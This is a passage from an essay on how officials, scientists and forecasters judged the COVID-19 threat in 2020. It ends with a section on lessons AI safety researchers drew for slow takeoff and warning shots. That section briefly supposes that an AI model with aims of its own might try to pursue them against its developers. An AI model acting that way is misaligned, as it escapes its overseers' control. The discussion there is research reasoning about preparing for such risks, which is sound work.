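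The best defence of Sunstein is that good forecasters were just as calm. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies prediction, had identified a group of "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records. According to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, on 20 February they gave a 3% chance that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. Two weeks after making the forecast, they saw no reason to change it. WHO had counted about 76,000 cases when they made the forecast, and its count passed 200,000 within a month.

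Even odds that low would have justified a good deal of worry. A 3% chance of an epidemic that infected half the country and killed 1% of those infected would have given the average American a 1.5 in 10,000 risk of dying. American regulators assume that people would want about $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, a figure that Sunstein himself cited a month later. By that measure, eliminating the risk would have been worth about $1,500 to the average person, though far less to a student and far more to an 80-year-old.

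This calculation leaves out the people a traveller might infect. Sunstein listed cancelled holidays and the avoidance of "whole nations" among the precautions people would take without adequate reason. Travellers from Europe were starting most of the American outbreaks at the time, so these precautions were useful.

There is also no good evidence that the public was exaggerating the risk in February. *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* (McColl, Debin and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people in France, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, taken between 12 and 21 February. The median respondent put their own risk of infection in the coming weeks at no more than 1%, and by early April about 5% of people in three of those countries and 15% in the United Kingdom had caught the virus. The respondents were volunteers from a flu-monitoring network,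 most of them French, and probably thought about infection more than other people did. In a French poll cited in *Does the Coronavirus Epidemic Take Advantage of Human Optimism Bias?* (Bottemanne, Morlaàs and colleagues, 2020), only 47% of respondents were worried and 75% still shook hands.

Writers used psychology to explain both overreaction and underreaction to the virus. On 1 February a column in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) argued that people feared the virus too much because they remembered Ebola and Zika. It attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. A year later *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic to Address Climate Change* (2021), which Slovic wrote with Howard Kunreuther, used the same heuristic to explain why Americans had feared the virus too little, since few of them had been seriously ill with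 SARS or H1N1. Sieroń (2020), in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?*, proposed that people who played down the threat had a different bias, a failure to grasp exponential growth. The psychologist Stefan Schubert observed that such explanations are easy to make up, and they cannot replace examining the disease itself.

### Headlines, hospitals and masks

Other writers blamed the press. On 19 February the journalism scholar Wahl-Jorgensen (2020) argued in *Feeling panicked about coronavirus?* that coverage of new epidemics often stokes unnecessary fear. Wenham (2020) and two colleagues at the London School of Economics had already objected to headlines about a "killer virus" on 31 January, in *Is reporting of the coronavirus producing viral panic?* They predicted that people with ordinary coughs would crowd into the health service, which "could prove to have a greater impact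 than the pathogen itself in the UK". They were sure the public's fear exceeded the threat, though they also said they were unqualified to judge how deadly the virus was.

Worried callers did swamp the NHS telephone advice line in March 2020, but in April emergency departments in England saw fewer than half as many patients as a year earlier. Some of the people who stayed away were having heart attacks. Fear and the official instruction to stay at home both contributed to this harm, which was the opposite of what Wenham had expected.

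In *The first American cases of coronavirus shouldn't spark a panic* (Washington Post, 28 February 2020), the historian E. Thomas Ewing warned that panic "may be the worst possible response". His example was the "Russian influenza" that reached New York in December 1889. A city health official called it "not dangerous", but within weeks deaths in the city rose from 762 one week to 1,202 the next. Ewing acknowledges that the authorities had underestimated the epidemic, which counts against his warning.

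Hostility to Chinese people, and to anyone mistaken for them, was a real harm. On 24 February a group of men beat up Jonathan Mok, a student from Singapore, on Oxford Street in London, and he reported that one of them had shouted about the coronavirus. In the United States, the campaign Stop AAPI Hate received about 1,500 reports of anti-Asian incidents in its first month, from mid-March. Officials needed to tell people that a Chinese neighbour was no more dangerous than any other, and could do so without playing down the virus.

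Mask buying was a harder case, because each purchase made sense for the buyer and hospitals were running short. On 29 February the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying that health workers needed them and that they did not protect the general public. Five weeks later the CDC advised the public to cover their faces. Adams would have done better to give only the first reason, which was true. Shoppers made the shortage worse, but the government had caused much of it by failing to refill its stockpile after 2009.

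### "Milan does not stop"

In Milan, fear of panic changed policy. On 23 February the authorities in Lombardy, the region around the city, ordered bars to close at 6 p.m. The rule lasted three days, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Coronavirus, Milano riapre i bar*. The mayor, Giuseppe Sala, pressed for the change that let bars serve customers at tables, then asked for museums to reopen. nss magazine's *Milano doesn't stop* (2020) called the closure a "48-hour nightmare".

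On 27 February Sala shared a video with the slogan "Milano non si ferma", or "Milan does not stop". The Rio Times (2020) reported that it praised the city's people for the results they achieved "because each day we are not afraid". Italy had recorded 12 deaths by then. The same day Nicola Zingaretti, leader of the Democratic Party, went for a drink in Milan to show support. On 5 March Sala broadcast a message to the world in English, saying that the city looked forward to welcoming visitors back. The Italian news agency ANSA carried the message. Two days later Zingaretti announced that he had the virus, and on 8 March the government locked down all of Lombardy.

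"It was a mistake," Sala told reporters on 26 March, when more than 4,400 people had died in the region. He said nobody had yet understood the power of the virus. That is only partly true, since the government had sealed off ten Lombard towns, some within an hour's drive of Milan, four days before the video came out.

Nobody can say how many infections the campaign caused. The virus had been spreading in Lombardy for weeks, and the reopened bars probably caused more infections than the video. But if cases were doubling every three days, they grew about tenfold in the ten days between the video and the lockdown, which was a very bad time to encourage people to go out.

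### The "new hoax" and the Woodward recordings

Boris Johnson had warned against panic in a speech at Greenwich in early February, but he was talking mainly about trade. At a rally in South Carolina on 28 February, three days after Nancy Messonnier's briefing, Trump said that the Democrats were politicising the coronavirus. He recalled his impeachment and the investigation into his links with Russia, and added, "this is their new hoax".

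Many of Trump's critics understood him to mean that the virus was a hoax. He said the next day that he had meant the Democrats' attempt to blame him for it. His explanation fits the speech better. The two earlier "hoaxes" he mentioned were accusations against him, and he told the crowd that the virus had killed nobody in the country so far but still could. The Washington Post's fact-checker also sided with him after Joe Biden's campaign edited the clip to suggest that he had called the virus a hoax.

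Even on this reading, Trump was alleging an overreaction. He told his supporters that much of the alarm was a political weapon, and those who believed him had less reason to prepare.

Donald Trump's conversation with Bob Woodward on 7 February shows that he did not think the danger was small. On 19 March he told Woodward why he had sounded different in public: "I still like playing it down, because I don't want to create a panic." Woodward released the recordings in September 2020, shortly before publishing his book *Rage*. Trump replied that he was a cheerleader for the country and did not want people to be frightened.

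Trump may have had other motives. He was running for re-election and paid close attention to share prices, and avoiding panic was the most public-spirited reason he could have given. But if he meant it, he did the opposite of what Sunstein recommended. Sunstein wanted officials to tell the public the odds so that people could judge for themselves, and Trump withheld an estimate that was more alarming than most people's own.

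### How rare panic is

Peter Sandman, who had advised officials on talking about risk for decades, and his colleague Jody Lanard, a physician, thought that allaying panic was the wrong aim. *Four COVID-19 Emails to Four Journalists* (Sandman, 2020) contains answers they sent to reporters between 25 and 27 February. Sandman asked reporters who mentioned panic whether anyone they knew was panicking. He defined panic as being too upset to think straight and therefore doing harmful or self-defeating things that one would otherwise avoid. By that definition, neither queuing for masks nor running uphill after a tsunami warning was panic.

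Sandman argued that warnings very rarely make indifferent people panic, because they are hard to scare. People who are already afraid often find candour calming, while false reassurance leaves them alone with their fear. Only those whose fear has driven them into denial need gentler handling. He also wrote that before the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, officials who knew a wave might be coming decided not to warn the public because they feared causing panic.

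Sociologists have interviewed survivors of floods, fires and earthquakes since the 1950s, and Lee Clarke, reviewing this work in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), concluded that people rarely lose control. At the World Trade Center in 2001, about 99% of people below the floors the aircraft hit got out, and survivors described orderly queues on the stairs. John Drury and other British psychologists studied the London bombings of 2005 and found many more accounts of people helping strangers than of people pushing past them.

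Most of this research is about sudden events that end within hours, whereas an epidemic gives people weeks to empty the shops. But shops can run out without anyone panicking. In March 2020 the market research firm Kantar found that only 3% of British shoppers who bought dried pasta had taken home extraordinary amounts. Most of the shortage came from millions of households buying a little extra.

Sandman's advice was to "err on the alarming side", because people forgive a warning that turns out to be excessive more easily than a reassurance that turns out to be deadly. He told officials to give about equal attention to the likeliest outcome and to the worst one that was "not vanishingly unlikely", to say loudly that they might be wrong, and to mention that the danger might fizzle out. This advice depends less on the odds than Sunstein's argument, which required knowing that the chance of a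 catastrophe was small. Sandman's advice applied as long as nobody could show that the chance was small enough to ignore, and in February nobody could.

Erring on the side of alarm has a drawback, because people can tire of repeated false alarms. But Sandman and Lanard were not reckless, and in one respect they were too optimistic. Sandman thought Messonnier should have said outright that Americans would never tolerate lockdowns of cities like those in China and Italy. Less than a month later, California ordered its residents to stay at home.

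### Second thoughts

On 26 March Sunstein published another column, *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, in Bloomberg Opinion. He now supported "expensive precautions". He cited an estimate by two University of Chicago economists that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths. At $10 million a life, the benefit came to $17 trillion, or over $8 trillion after adjusting for the ages of the people saved. A team at the University of Wyoming estimated that the benefits of stricter measures would exceed their cost by about $5 trillion. Sunstein warned that a very slow economic recovery could wipe out this gain.

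Sunstein did not mention his February column. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, complained on his blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, that Sunstein wrote about other people's errors of thinking but would not examine his own. In the comments under the post *Stasi's back in town* (2020), Gelman allowed that Sunstein had "kinda" corrected the mistake but said he had not admitted it. Sunstein had some excuse for changing his mind, because the estimates had come out only days earlier. But in February he had told people who already held something like his March view that a quirk of the mind was misleading them.

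Not everyone had retreated by 20 April 2020, when the risk consultant Sweta Chakraborty published *How Risk Perceptions, Not Evidence, Have Driven Harmful Policies on COVID-19*, arguing that the disease has all the features that make the public judge a risk more likely than its "base-rate statistics" imply. But a new disease has no settled base rate, so her argument has the same gap as Sunstein's column.

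A more modest defence came from Jon Sutton, the editor of the British magazine The Psychologist. In his interview with Ritchie, *We need a certain amount of humility* (Sutton, 2020), he suggested that the early articles had been partly right, because most people faced less personal risk than the coverage implied. There is some evidence for this, but it comes from March and April. By then the median respondent in the survey by McColl and colleagues put their own chance of infection in the coming weeks at 10% to 20%, well above the roughly 5% of people who had caught the virus in France, Italy and Switzerland. That share stayed so low partly because governments and frightened people had closed so much down.

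## John Ioannidis and the argument for waiting for better data

By mid-March 2020, schools were closing across Europe and the United States, and few scientists still said that flu was worse. Critics who saw an overreaction now mostly objected to the response to the virus. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine known for showing how often published medical findings are wrong, made the most serious version of this argument on 17 March in STAT, an American health and medicine news site.

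In *A fiasco in the making?*, Ioannidis (2020) wrote that governments were making momentous decisions on "utterly unreliable" data. No country had tested a random sample of its people, so nobody knew whether the official counts were missing infections "by a factor of three or 300". He called WHO's case fatality rate of 3.4% meaningless because most of the people tested were already very ill. If the true rate was below that of flu, he wrote, locking down the world might be "totally irrational", like an elephant jumping off a cliff to escape a house cat.

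Ioannidis was right about the data, and the random-sample testing he proposed would have been cheap and useful. The Daily Wire, a conservative American site, summarised the essay in a headline (*Stanford Professor*, 2020) as showing that "we're severely overreacting", a stronger claim than any he had written.

### Where the 10,000 deaths came from

Ioannidis based his estimate of the fatality rate on the cruise ship Diamond Princess, where seven of about 700 infected people had died by then, or 1%. He adjusted for the passengers' greater age and estimated a rate of 0.125% for Americans. Because seven deaths are so few, he allowed for a rate five times lower or higher. He also considered that some patients might still die and that tourists might be healthier or sicker than other people, and gave a final range of 0.05% to 1%.

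That range was reasonable at the time. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites an Imperial College London estimate from October 2020 that put the infection fatality rate at about 1.2% in the United Kingdom and 0.46% worldwide. But the bottom of the range soon proved too low for rich countries. By late April the virus had killed about 0.2% of all New York City residents, infected or not.

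Ioannidis then took a fatality rate of 0.3%, assumed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus, and arrived at about 10,000 deaths, which he said nobody would have noticed among the usual deaths from flu-like illness. The 1% was the weak step, because he gave no reason for it when hardly anyone was immune and each patient was infecting two or more others. In his "most pessimistic scenario", which he said he did not espouse, 60% of the world's people caught the virus. The table applies the 1% and 60% shares to 330 million Americans, using his own fatality rates.

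| Share of Americans infected | Deaths at a fatality rate of 0.05% | Deaths at 0.3% | Deaths at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,650 | 9,900 | 33,000 |
| 60% | 99,000 | 594,000 | 1,980,000 |

If 60% of people were infected, even the lowest fatality rate would mean more deaths than a bad flu season. The example therefore sounded reassuring because Ioannidis assumed that few people would be infected, not because of the fatality rate he had estimated. He also noted that 68 Americans had died by 16 March and asked whether a rise to 680, 6,800, 68,000 and 680,000 was "a realistic scenario, or bad science fiction". The United States passed 68,000 deaths in early May 2020 and 680,000 in September 2021.

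### "We know enough to act"

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, replied in STAT the next day, after talking with Ioannidis by telephone. In *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*, Lipsitch (2020) agreed that the data were poor and that the United States had tested a smaller share of its population than almost any other rich country. But he thought the missing figures mattered less than Ioannidis believed.

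The number of critically ill patients is the number of infections multiplied by the share of them that become critical. Nobody knew either figure, but hospitals could count the patients. If there were ten times as many infections as doctors thought, each was a tenth as likely to become critical, and the wards in Lombardy were just as full. At the peak in Wuhan, so many people were critically ill that the same proportion of Americans would have filled every intensive care bed in the United States. Patients take about three weeks to become critically ill, so a government that waits until hospitals are full acts too late to keep them from overflowing. Lipsitch told the Harvard Gazette (*Public urged to ramp up social distancing, increase coronavirus tests*, 2020) that Guangzhou, a Chinese city that acted early, needed a hundredth as many beds at its peak as Wuhan.

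If a large part of the population had already caught the virus without knowing it, immunity would soon have stopped the spread. Lipsitch replied that, at a reproduction number of about 2, nearly half of the population would have to be immune, and no country was anywhere near that. Ioannidis's own figures support Lipsitch. The United States had fewer than 5,000 confirmed cases on 16 March. Even with 300 infections for every confirmed case, the true number was at most 1.5 million, under half of 1% of the population, and the epidemic could still grow a hundredfold.

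Lipsitch was less persuasive about what to do. He wrote that the only options for the moment were long-term social distancing and overwhelmed hospitals. He admitted that months or years of distancing were hard to imagine, and he did not estimate the harm they would do.

### When acting is worth the cost

Seven weeks before the exchange in STAT, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) had argued that ignorance about the virus was itself a reason to act. In *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, a note dated 26 January, they urged governments to restrict travel and contact at once. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, was known for *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events with huge effects, and Yaneer Bar-Yam ran the New England Complex Systems Institute, which published the note. The three reasoned that whatever was still unknown about the virus was more likely to make the problem worse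 than better. For example, if people without symptoms could infect others, checking temperatures at airports would not work.

The three were right about that example and far ahead of most governments. They were one-sided about the death rate, because they mentioned only the error that makes early figures too low. They also rejected ordinary cost-benefit analysis, arguing that a small risk of extinction, taken often enough, ends in extinction. Applied strictly, this argument would require governments to restrict travel for every new pathogen, though most fade away.

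A simple rule can take the costs into account. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would do damage *D*. An action costs *C* whether or not the catastrophe comes, and it would prevent a part of the damage, *L*. A government that does nothing faces an expected loss of *pD*. If it acts, its expected loss is *C* + *p*(*D* − *L*). Acting is better when

*C* + *p*(*D* − *L*) < *pD*, which simplifies to *pL* > *C*.

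So a government should act when *p*, the probability of the catastrophe, is greater than *C*/*L*, the cost of acting divided by the loss it can avert. This can be true even when the catastrophe is unlikely.

Suppose the catastrophe is an epidemic that infects half of all Americans and kills 1% of those infected, or 1.65 million people, and that preventing a death is worth $5 million, about the age-adjusted value Sunstein used in March. The other figures in the table are rough assumptions. Masks and tests cost $2.5 billion, the amount the White House requested from Congress on 24 February, and prevent 1% of the deaths. A two-month lockdown costs $2 trillion, counting lost output and harm to schooling and health, and prevents 40% of the deaths, or 10% if it mostly postpones them.

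| Action | Cost | Deaths prevented if the catastrophe comes | Value of preventing them | Worth doing if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering masks and tests | $2.5 billion | 16,500 | $82.5 billion | 3% |
| Lockdown that prevents 40% of deaths | $2 trillion | 660,000 | $3.3 trillion | 61% |
| Lockdown that prevents 10% of deaths | $2 trillion | 165,000 | $825 billion | Never worth doing |

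Someone who gave the catastrophe a 10% chance in early February should therefore have wanted masks and tests immediately but opposed a lockdown. These positions are consistent, though people often argued in 2020 as if anyone worried about the virus had to favour closing everything. The case for masks was even stronger than the table suggests, because the national stockpile was far below its target and the masks could have been saved for a later emergency.

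By the middle of March the argument was about lockdowns. Lipsitch thought that an uncontrolled epidemic was almost certain to be disastrous. Ioannidis was unsure of that, and he also doubted that lockdowns worked. In the table's terms, he feared that they would cost $2 trillion and achieve very little. Both doubts were legitimate, and better data could have reduced them. But waiting is also risky, since infections that double every three days grow fivefold in a week. It is sensible only if the information is likely to arrive soon and to change the decision.

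The data did not settle the matter when they came. In early April Ioannidis helped run a survey of antibodies, which show past infection, in Santa Clara County, California. Fifty of 3,330 volunteers tested positive, and the team inferred a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%. But a test with a false positive rate of 1% would have produced about 33 of the 50 positives, so statisticians disputed the estimate for months.

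### Fat tails

Applying the rule requires an estimate of how bad the catastrophe could be, and past epidemics are an obvious source. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Half killed fewer than 76,000, but the average death toll was 4.9 million because a few, such as the Black Death, killed far more people than the rest.

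Statisticians call such a pattern fat-tailed. In a thin-tailed quantity such as human height, extreme values are too rare to affect the average much. In a fat-tailed one, the probability of exceeding a large value *x* falls only as a power of *x*, roughly *x*^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate corresponds to an α of about 0.62, which means that epidemics that kill at least ten times as many people are only about four times rarer. Each step up in size therefore adds more to the expected death toll than the step below it, and the average of past epidemics is likely to be too low, because the worst possible epidemic has probably not happened yet.

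With an α below 1, the mathematical average is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb pointed out that the real average must be finite, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. After adjusting for this ceiling, they estimated an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic.

They concluded that comparing an epidemic with car accidents, as Trump had done, is a mistake because road deaths are thin-tailed and vary little from year to year. They also concluded that governments should not base precautions on the average outcome of an epidemiological model, and noted that Dutch engineers build dykes for extreme sea levels.

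Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a different curve, the log-normal, to the same 72 epidemics. The two curves look very similar over the range of the data, but the log-normal has a finite average. For the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths, he could not show that either curve was better, but the log-normal fitted significantly better once he included smaller ones. This weakens the claim that averages are meaningless for pandemics, but it makes little difference to the case for precaution, because the average of Corral's fitted log-normal, before he cuts it off at 1,000 deaths, is about 600 times its median.

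Ioannidis objected that the 72 epidemics are the famous ones and that thousands of smaller outbreaks have been forgotten. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, replied that they were studying large epidemics on purpose, and that the estimated tail stayed about the same when they used only 30 of the 72, picked at random.

Both sides were partly right. Leaving small outbreaks out of the record barely changes estimates of how bad the worst epidemics are, but it greatly raises the estimated chance that a new outbreak becomes one of them. About one in ten of the recorded epidemics killed more than 6.5 million people. If the record contains only a tenth of the epidemics below that size, the true share is about one in a hundred. History alone therefore gave little reason to expect a catastrophe from any particular outbreak. The reason for alarm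 in February 2020 was evidence that this virus was spreading efficiently in several countries. Because the distribution of epidemic deaths has a fat tail, even a modest probability of catastrophe deserved attention.

### The exchange in the *International Journal of Forecasting*

Two forecasters, Pierre Pinson and Spyros Makridakis, thought a debate between Ioannidis and Taleb would be valuable and invited both to write. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis and Taleb posted short pieces at the same time on 11 June, then wrote longer papers for the institute's journal.

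In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner listed predictions that had proved far too high. New York officials had expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital on 10 April. The physician Ezekiel Emanuel had predicted in late March that the United States would have 100 million cases within four weeks, but it had confirmed fewer than a million by then. Ioannidis and his colleagues argued that such forecasts had frightened people away from hospitals and led governments to adopt measures whose harms nobody had modelled. The forecasts were too high partly because people stayed at home, but that cannot excuse one that was a hundred times too high.

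Later research supports them on the quality of the models. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models on the CDC's list predicted cases no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that forecasts were worst when cases were rising or falling fast, which is when governments most need them.

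Taleb's team agreed that the forecasts were bad but thought it was a mistake to want a single number at all. They thought Ioannidis had committed the "delay fallacy", the argument that we should decide nothing now because we will know more later. They wrote that passengers who doubt the pilot's skill get off the plane while they can. Andrew Gelman, the Columbia statistician, agreed with them on forecasting, remarking that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

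Ioannidis denied asking anyone to wait. He said that he had supported an immediate lockdown while 50 million deaths seemed possible, and that his essay had presented 10,000 American deaths as one extreme and a disaster like the 1918 flu as the other. The essay did not predict 10,000 deaths, and critics who said it did were unfair to him. But he had called the fatality rate behind that figure a "mid-range guess" and had disowned the pessimistic scenario, so readers could easily tell that he leaned toward the low end. He acknowledged in the journal that some of his forecasts had failed.

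His better argument was about the harm that the measures could do. Taleb's team had compared precautions to seat belts and fire insurance. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that masks and hand washing were like seat belts, but that a long lockdown was like insuring a house "at a price higher than the value of the house". They also said that anyone planning for the worst case of the virus should do the same for the measures, and cited a projection that disrupted care would cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025. WHO later attributed almost half a million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2022 to disruption, so the harm was real, though the virus itself caused some of the disruption.

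The two sides held similar views on early action. Taleb's team called lockdowns "drastic shotgun measures" and the result of neglecting cheap steps such as border quarantine, masks and a ban on large gatherings. Ioannidis praised Taiwan and Singapore for testing early and tracing contacts. Neither side's argument supports what most Western governments did in February.

Taleb has also attacked the use of yes-or-no forecasts for such events, in a dispute with the psychologist Philip Tetlock that continued in *The Probability Conflation* (2023). The superforecasters' 3% forecast in February 2020, for example, did not show how far above 200,000 cases WHO's count might go or what might happen in April, the information that mattered for deciding whether to buy masks.

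### What the specialists expected

In the week that Ioannidis published his essay, 18 specialists in modelling infectious disease answered a survey about how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich had begun sending out such surveys in February. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, averaged the answers into a single distribution, which gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and a nearly 50% chance of more than 250,000. The country had recorded fewer than 100 deaths at the time, and by 31 December it had reported 336,802.

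The specialists were much closer to the actual death toll than Ioannidis's figure of 10,000, though they were uncertain enough that their 90% range, which began at 6,000 deaths, included it. They also knew that governments would respond, so they must have expected more deaths without a response. Their figures would have amply justified buying masks and tests, and were a reasonable basis for much stronger measures.

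Their short-term forecasts were poor. In the first four surveys, the median forecast of confirmed cases a few days ahead was 51% too low on average. In the survey of 16 and 17 March, as Recchia and colleagues noted, the 80% range for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500 cases, but the actual number was 139,061. British specialists also guessed too low. In April, Recchia's team asked 140 epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians how many people in the United Kingdom would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. Their median answer was 30,000, and the official count was 75,346. Members of the public guessed 20,000.

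These surveys count against the idea that specialists as a group exaggerated the danger. The forecasts that Ioannidis collected were mostly about hospital beds, and newspapers had reported them because they were dramatic. When researchers surveyed whole panels of specialists, their estimates were usually too low.

### Alexander on acting without proof

In April 2020 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a different account of what had gone wrong. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, published on Slate Star Codex, he pointed out that the superforecasters and the stock market had also missed the pandemic. He therefore blamed journalists and officials for treating "probably not" as "no", rather than for failing to predict it. In his view, someone who thought in February that there was a 10% chance of a global disaster should have made that the headline.

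Alexander had noticed the same habit in a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing people's brains after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Members of an online forum about probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for the procedure, gave it a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in it gave it 15%. He thought the comparison group rounded 15% down to "it won't work", while the forum members asked whether a 12% chance was worth the price.

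He thought medicine had encouraged the habit. Doctors learn to reject a treatment until trials have proved that it works, because plausible treatments have often failed. The rule is sensible for new drugs, but it led health agencies to say that masks did not protect the public when they meant that nobody had proved that they did.

Alexander's examples of good judgement were writers who had not predicted the pandemic. On 6 February Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, wrote that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and urged readers to stock up on food. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had passed on a CDC warning of a million Ebola cases, but about 30,000 occurred. In 2020 she was among the first to tell Americans to prepare for the coronavirus. He argued that both of her warnings were reasonable because the danger was large enough each time to prepare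 for.

The argument is persuasive about cheap measures, but Alexander extended it too far. He wrote that a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would justify tough measures such as quarantine and social distancing. That chance probably would have justified quarantining travellers, but with the costs assumed in the table above, a national lockdown would have been worthwhile only if the chance were above 61%. He also had no evidence that people who took the virus seriously had given it the same odds as those who did not, and some of those who took it seriously may have judged the virus better.

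Several people outside public health reacted early. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named eight, including Bill Gates, the economist Robin Hanson, the physician and sociologist Nicholas Christakis and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, Aaronson described a friend's email of 4 February asking about the risk, and regretted not doing more in response to the worries of people whose judgement he trusted.

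Online forums where people discussed probability and large risks have since received much credit for early warnings, some of it undeserved. In late January a writer on a forum for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and time, put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year at over 2%. That implies an expected toll of at least a million deaths, so the post was a serious, well-reasoned warning. But many other posts that people later cited discussed hand washing or the long-term effects of infection, not whether a pandemic was likely. One regular reader thought the related forum LessWrong had been about as useful a warning as talking with Chinese-American colleagues at lunch.

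### The later case against the lockdowns

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, gave the charge of overreaction its fullest academic treatment five years after the essay in STAT. Macedo and Lee had not opposed the measures from the start, and they mainly criticized how governments and universities had made decisions.

Macedo and Lee began with a 2019 WHO review of non-pharmaceutical measures against flu, which judged the evidence for most of them weak and advised against quarantining people who had only been exposed. They argued that officials set this caution aside within weeks in early 2020, with no new evidence that lockdowns would work without excessive harm. They found that, until vaccines arrived, American states with longer and stricter closures did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates, and Republican and Democratic states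 fared about equally. Death rates in Republican and Democratic states diverged only afterwards, when fewer people in Republican states were vaccinated. Macedo and Lee also criticised senior officials for treating scientists who opposed lockdowns as a fringe to discredit.

Public health critics of the book objected most strongly to its comparison of states. The virus hit New York and New Jersey before anyone had closed anything, so two Democratic states with strict rules began with huge death tolls. Governors also tended to tighten rules when deaths were rising, so strict rules would go along with more deaths even if the rules helped. Almost every state closed at about the same time in March, and people had begun staying home before the orders, so the states differed too little to show what would have happened if a state had done nothing. These are good objections, and they show that the comparison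 cannot prove that lockdowns failed, though they don't prove that the long closures worked.

The evidence on schools is harder for defenders of the closures to answer. Denmark reopened its primary schools in April 2020, while many American districts taught remotely into the spring of 2021. In 2022, American nine- and thirteen-year-olds showed record or near-record falls in mathematics scores on national tests. Children were at very low risk from the virus, and by the autumn of 2020 officials had evidence from Europe that schools could open with modest precautions. By then, the harm of keeping them closed was much clearer than the benefit.

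Macedo and Lee's case therefore vindicates part of what Ioannidis wrote in March: that governments were adopting costly measures with little idea of how long they would last or what harm they would do. It gives much less support to what people had said in February. Those who called the virus a lesser threat than flu were wrong by a wide margin, and the book does not defend them. Others said the public was panicking, though most people had changed nothing that month. Nobody in a Western government was proposing a national lockdown in early February, when the decisions open to officials were about tests, masks, hospital plans and travellers. Any official who put off those steps because of complaints of overreaction made a lockdown more likely, which is close to what Hallett concluded about Britain.

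Sweden is the closest thing to a test. It kept primary schools open and relied mostly on advice, and its excess deaths over 2020 to 2022 were among the lowest in Europe, though in 2020 it lost far more people than Norway or Finland did. Swedes also stayed away from restaurants and offices without being ordered to. In February 2022 a commission appointed by the Swedish government concluded that relying on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that Sweden should have taken stronger action in February and March 2020.

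## What AI safety researchers concluded from the pandemic

Researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI on LessWrong, a forum that later received some undeserved credit for early warnings about the coronavirus. By mid-2020 its members were asking what the pandemic implied for AI safety. They thought governments might one day have to act against dangerous AI before the harm was obvious, and most governments had just failed to act that early against the virus.

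The faster AI improves, the less time governments would have. Researchers call the passage from ordinary AI to systems that transform the world a "takeoff". Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years, and only after that first doubles within one year. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything on record. In a fast takeoff, very powerful AI would arrive suddenly.

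Most researchers consider a slow takeoff safer, as *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* notes, partly because people would gain experience with weaker systems first. They also hope for warning shots, meaning limited disasters or near-disasters that might move governments to act before a larger one. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to expect such warnings, though early writers on AI risk mostly did not. Companies replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own might try to pursue them before it was capable of succeeding. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes partial failures more likely.

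### Three hopes that failed in 2020

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, doubted that a slow takeoff would help much. Her *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) listed three benefits people hope to gain from one: the chance to learn from experience, time to act on warning signs, and a timely consensus that the problem is serious. She argued that the pandemic had offered all three, but most of the world's institutions had wasted them.

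Governments had learned from SARS, she wrote, but they did not adapt the lessons to a virus that spreads before symptoms. Advanced AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make the safeguards used on them stop working. British planners fit her description well, since they modelled their scenario for a new infection on SARS and expected 200 deaths. Taiwan and South Korea are counterexamples, because the lessons they had learned from SARS and MERS served them well against a different virus.

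Krakovna's point about warning signs has the best evidence behind it. After years of warnings from experts, Western governments had at least a month when they could have bought protective equipment and expanded testing. Such purchases were cheap, and people understood the danger. She thought the governments' failure to act was a bad sign for AI, where the danger is harder to picture.

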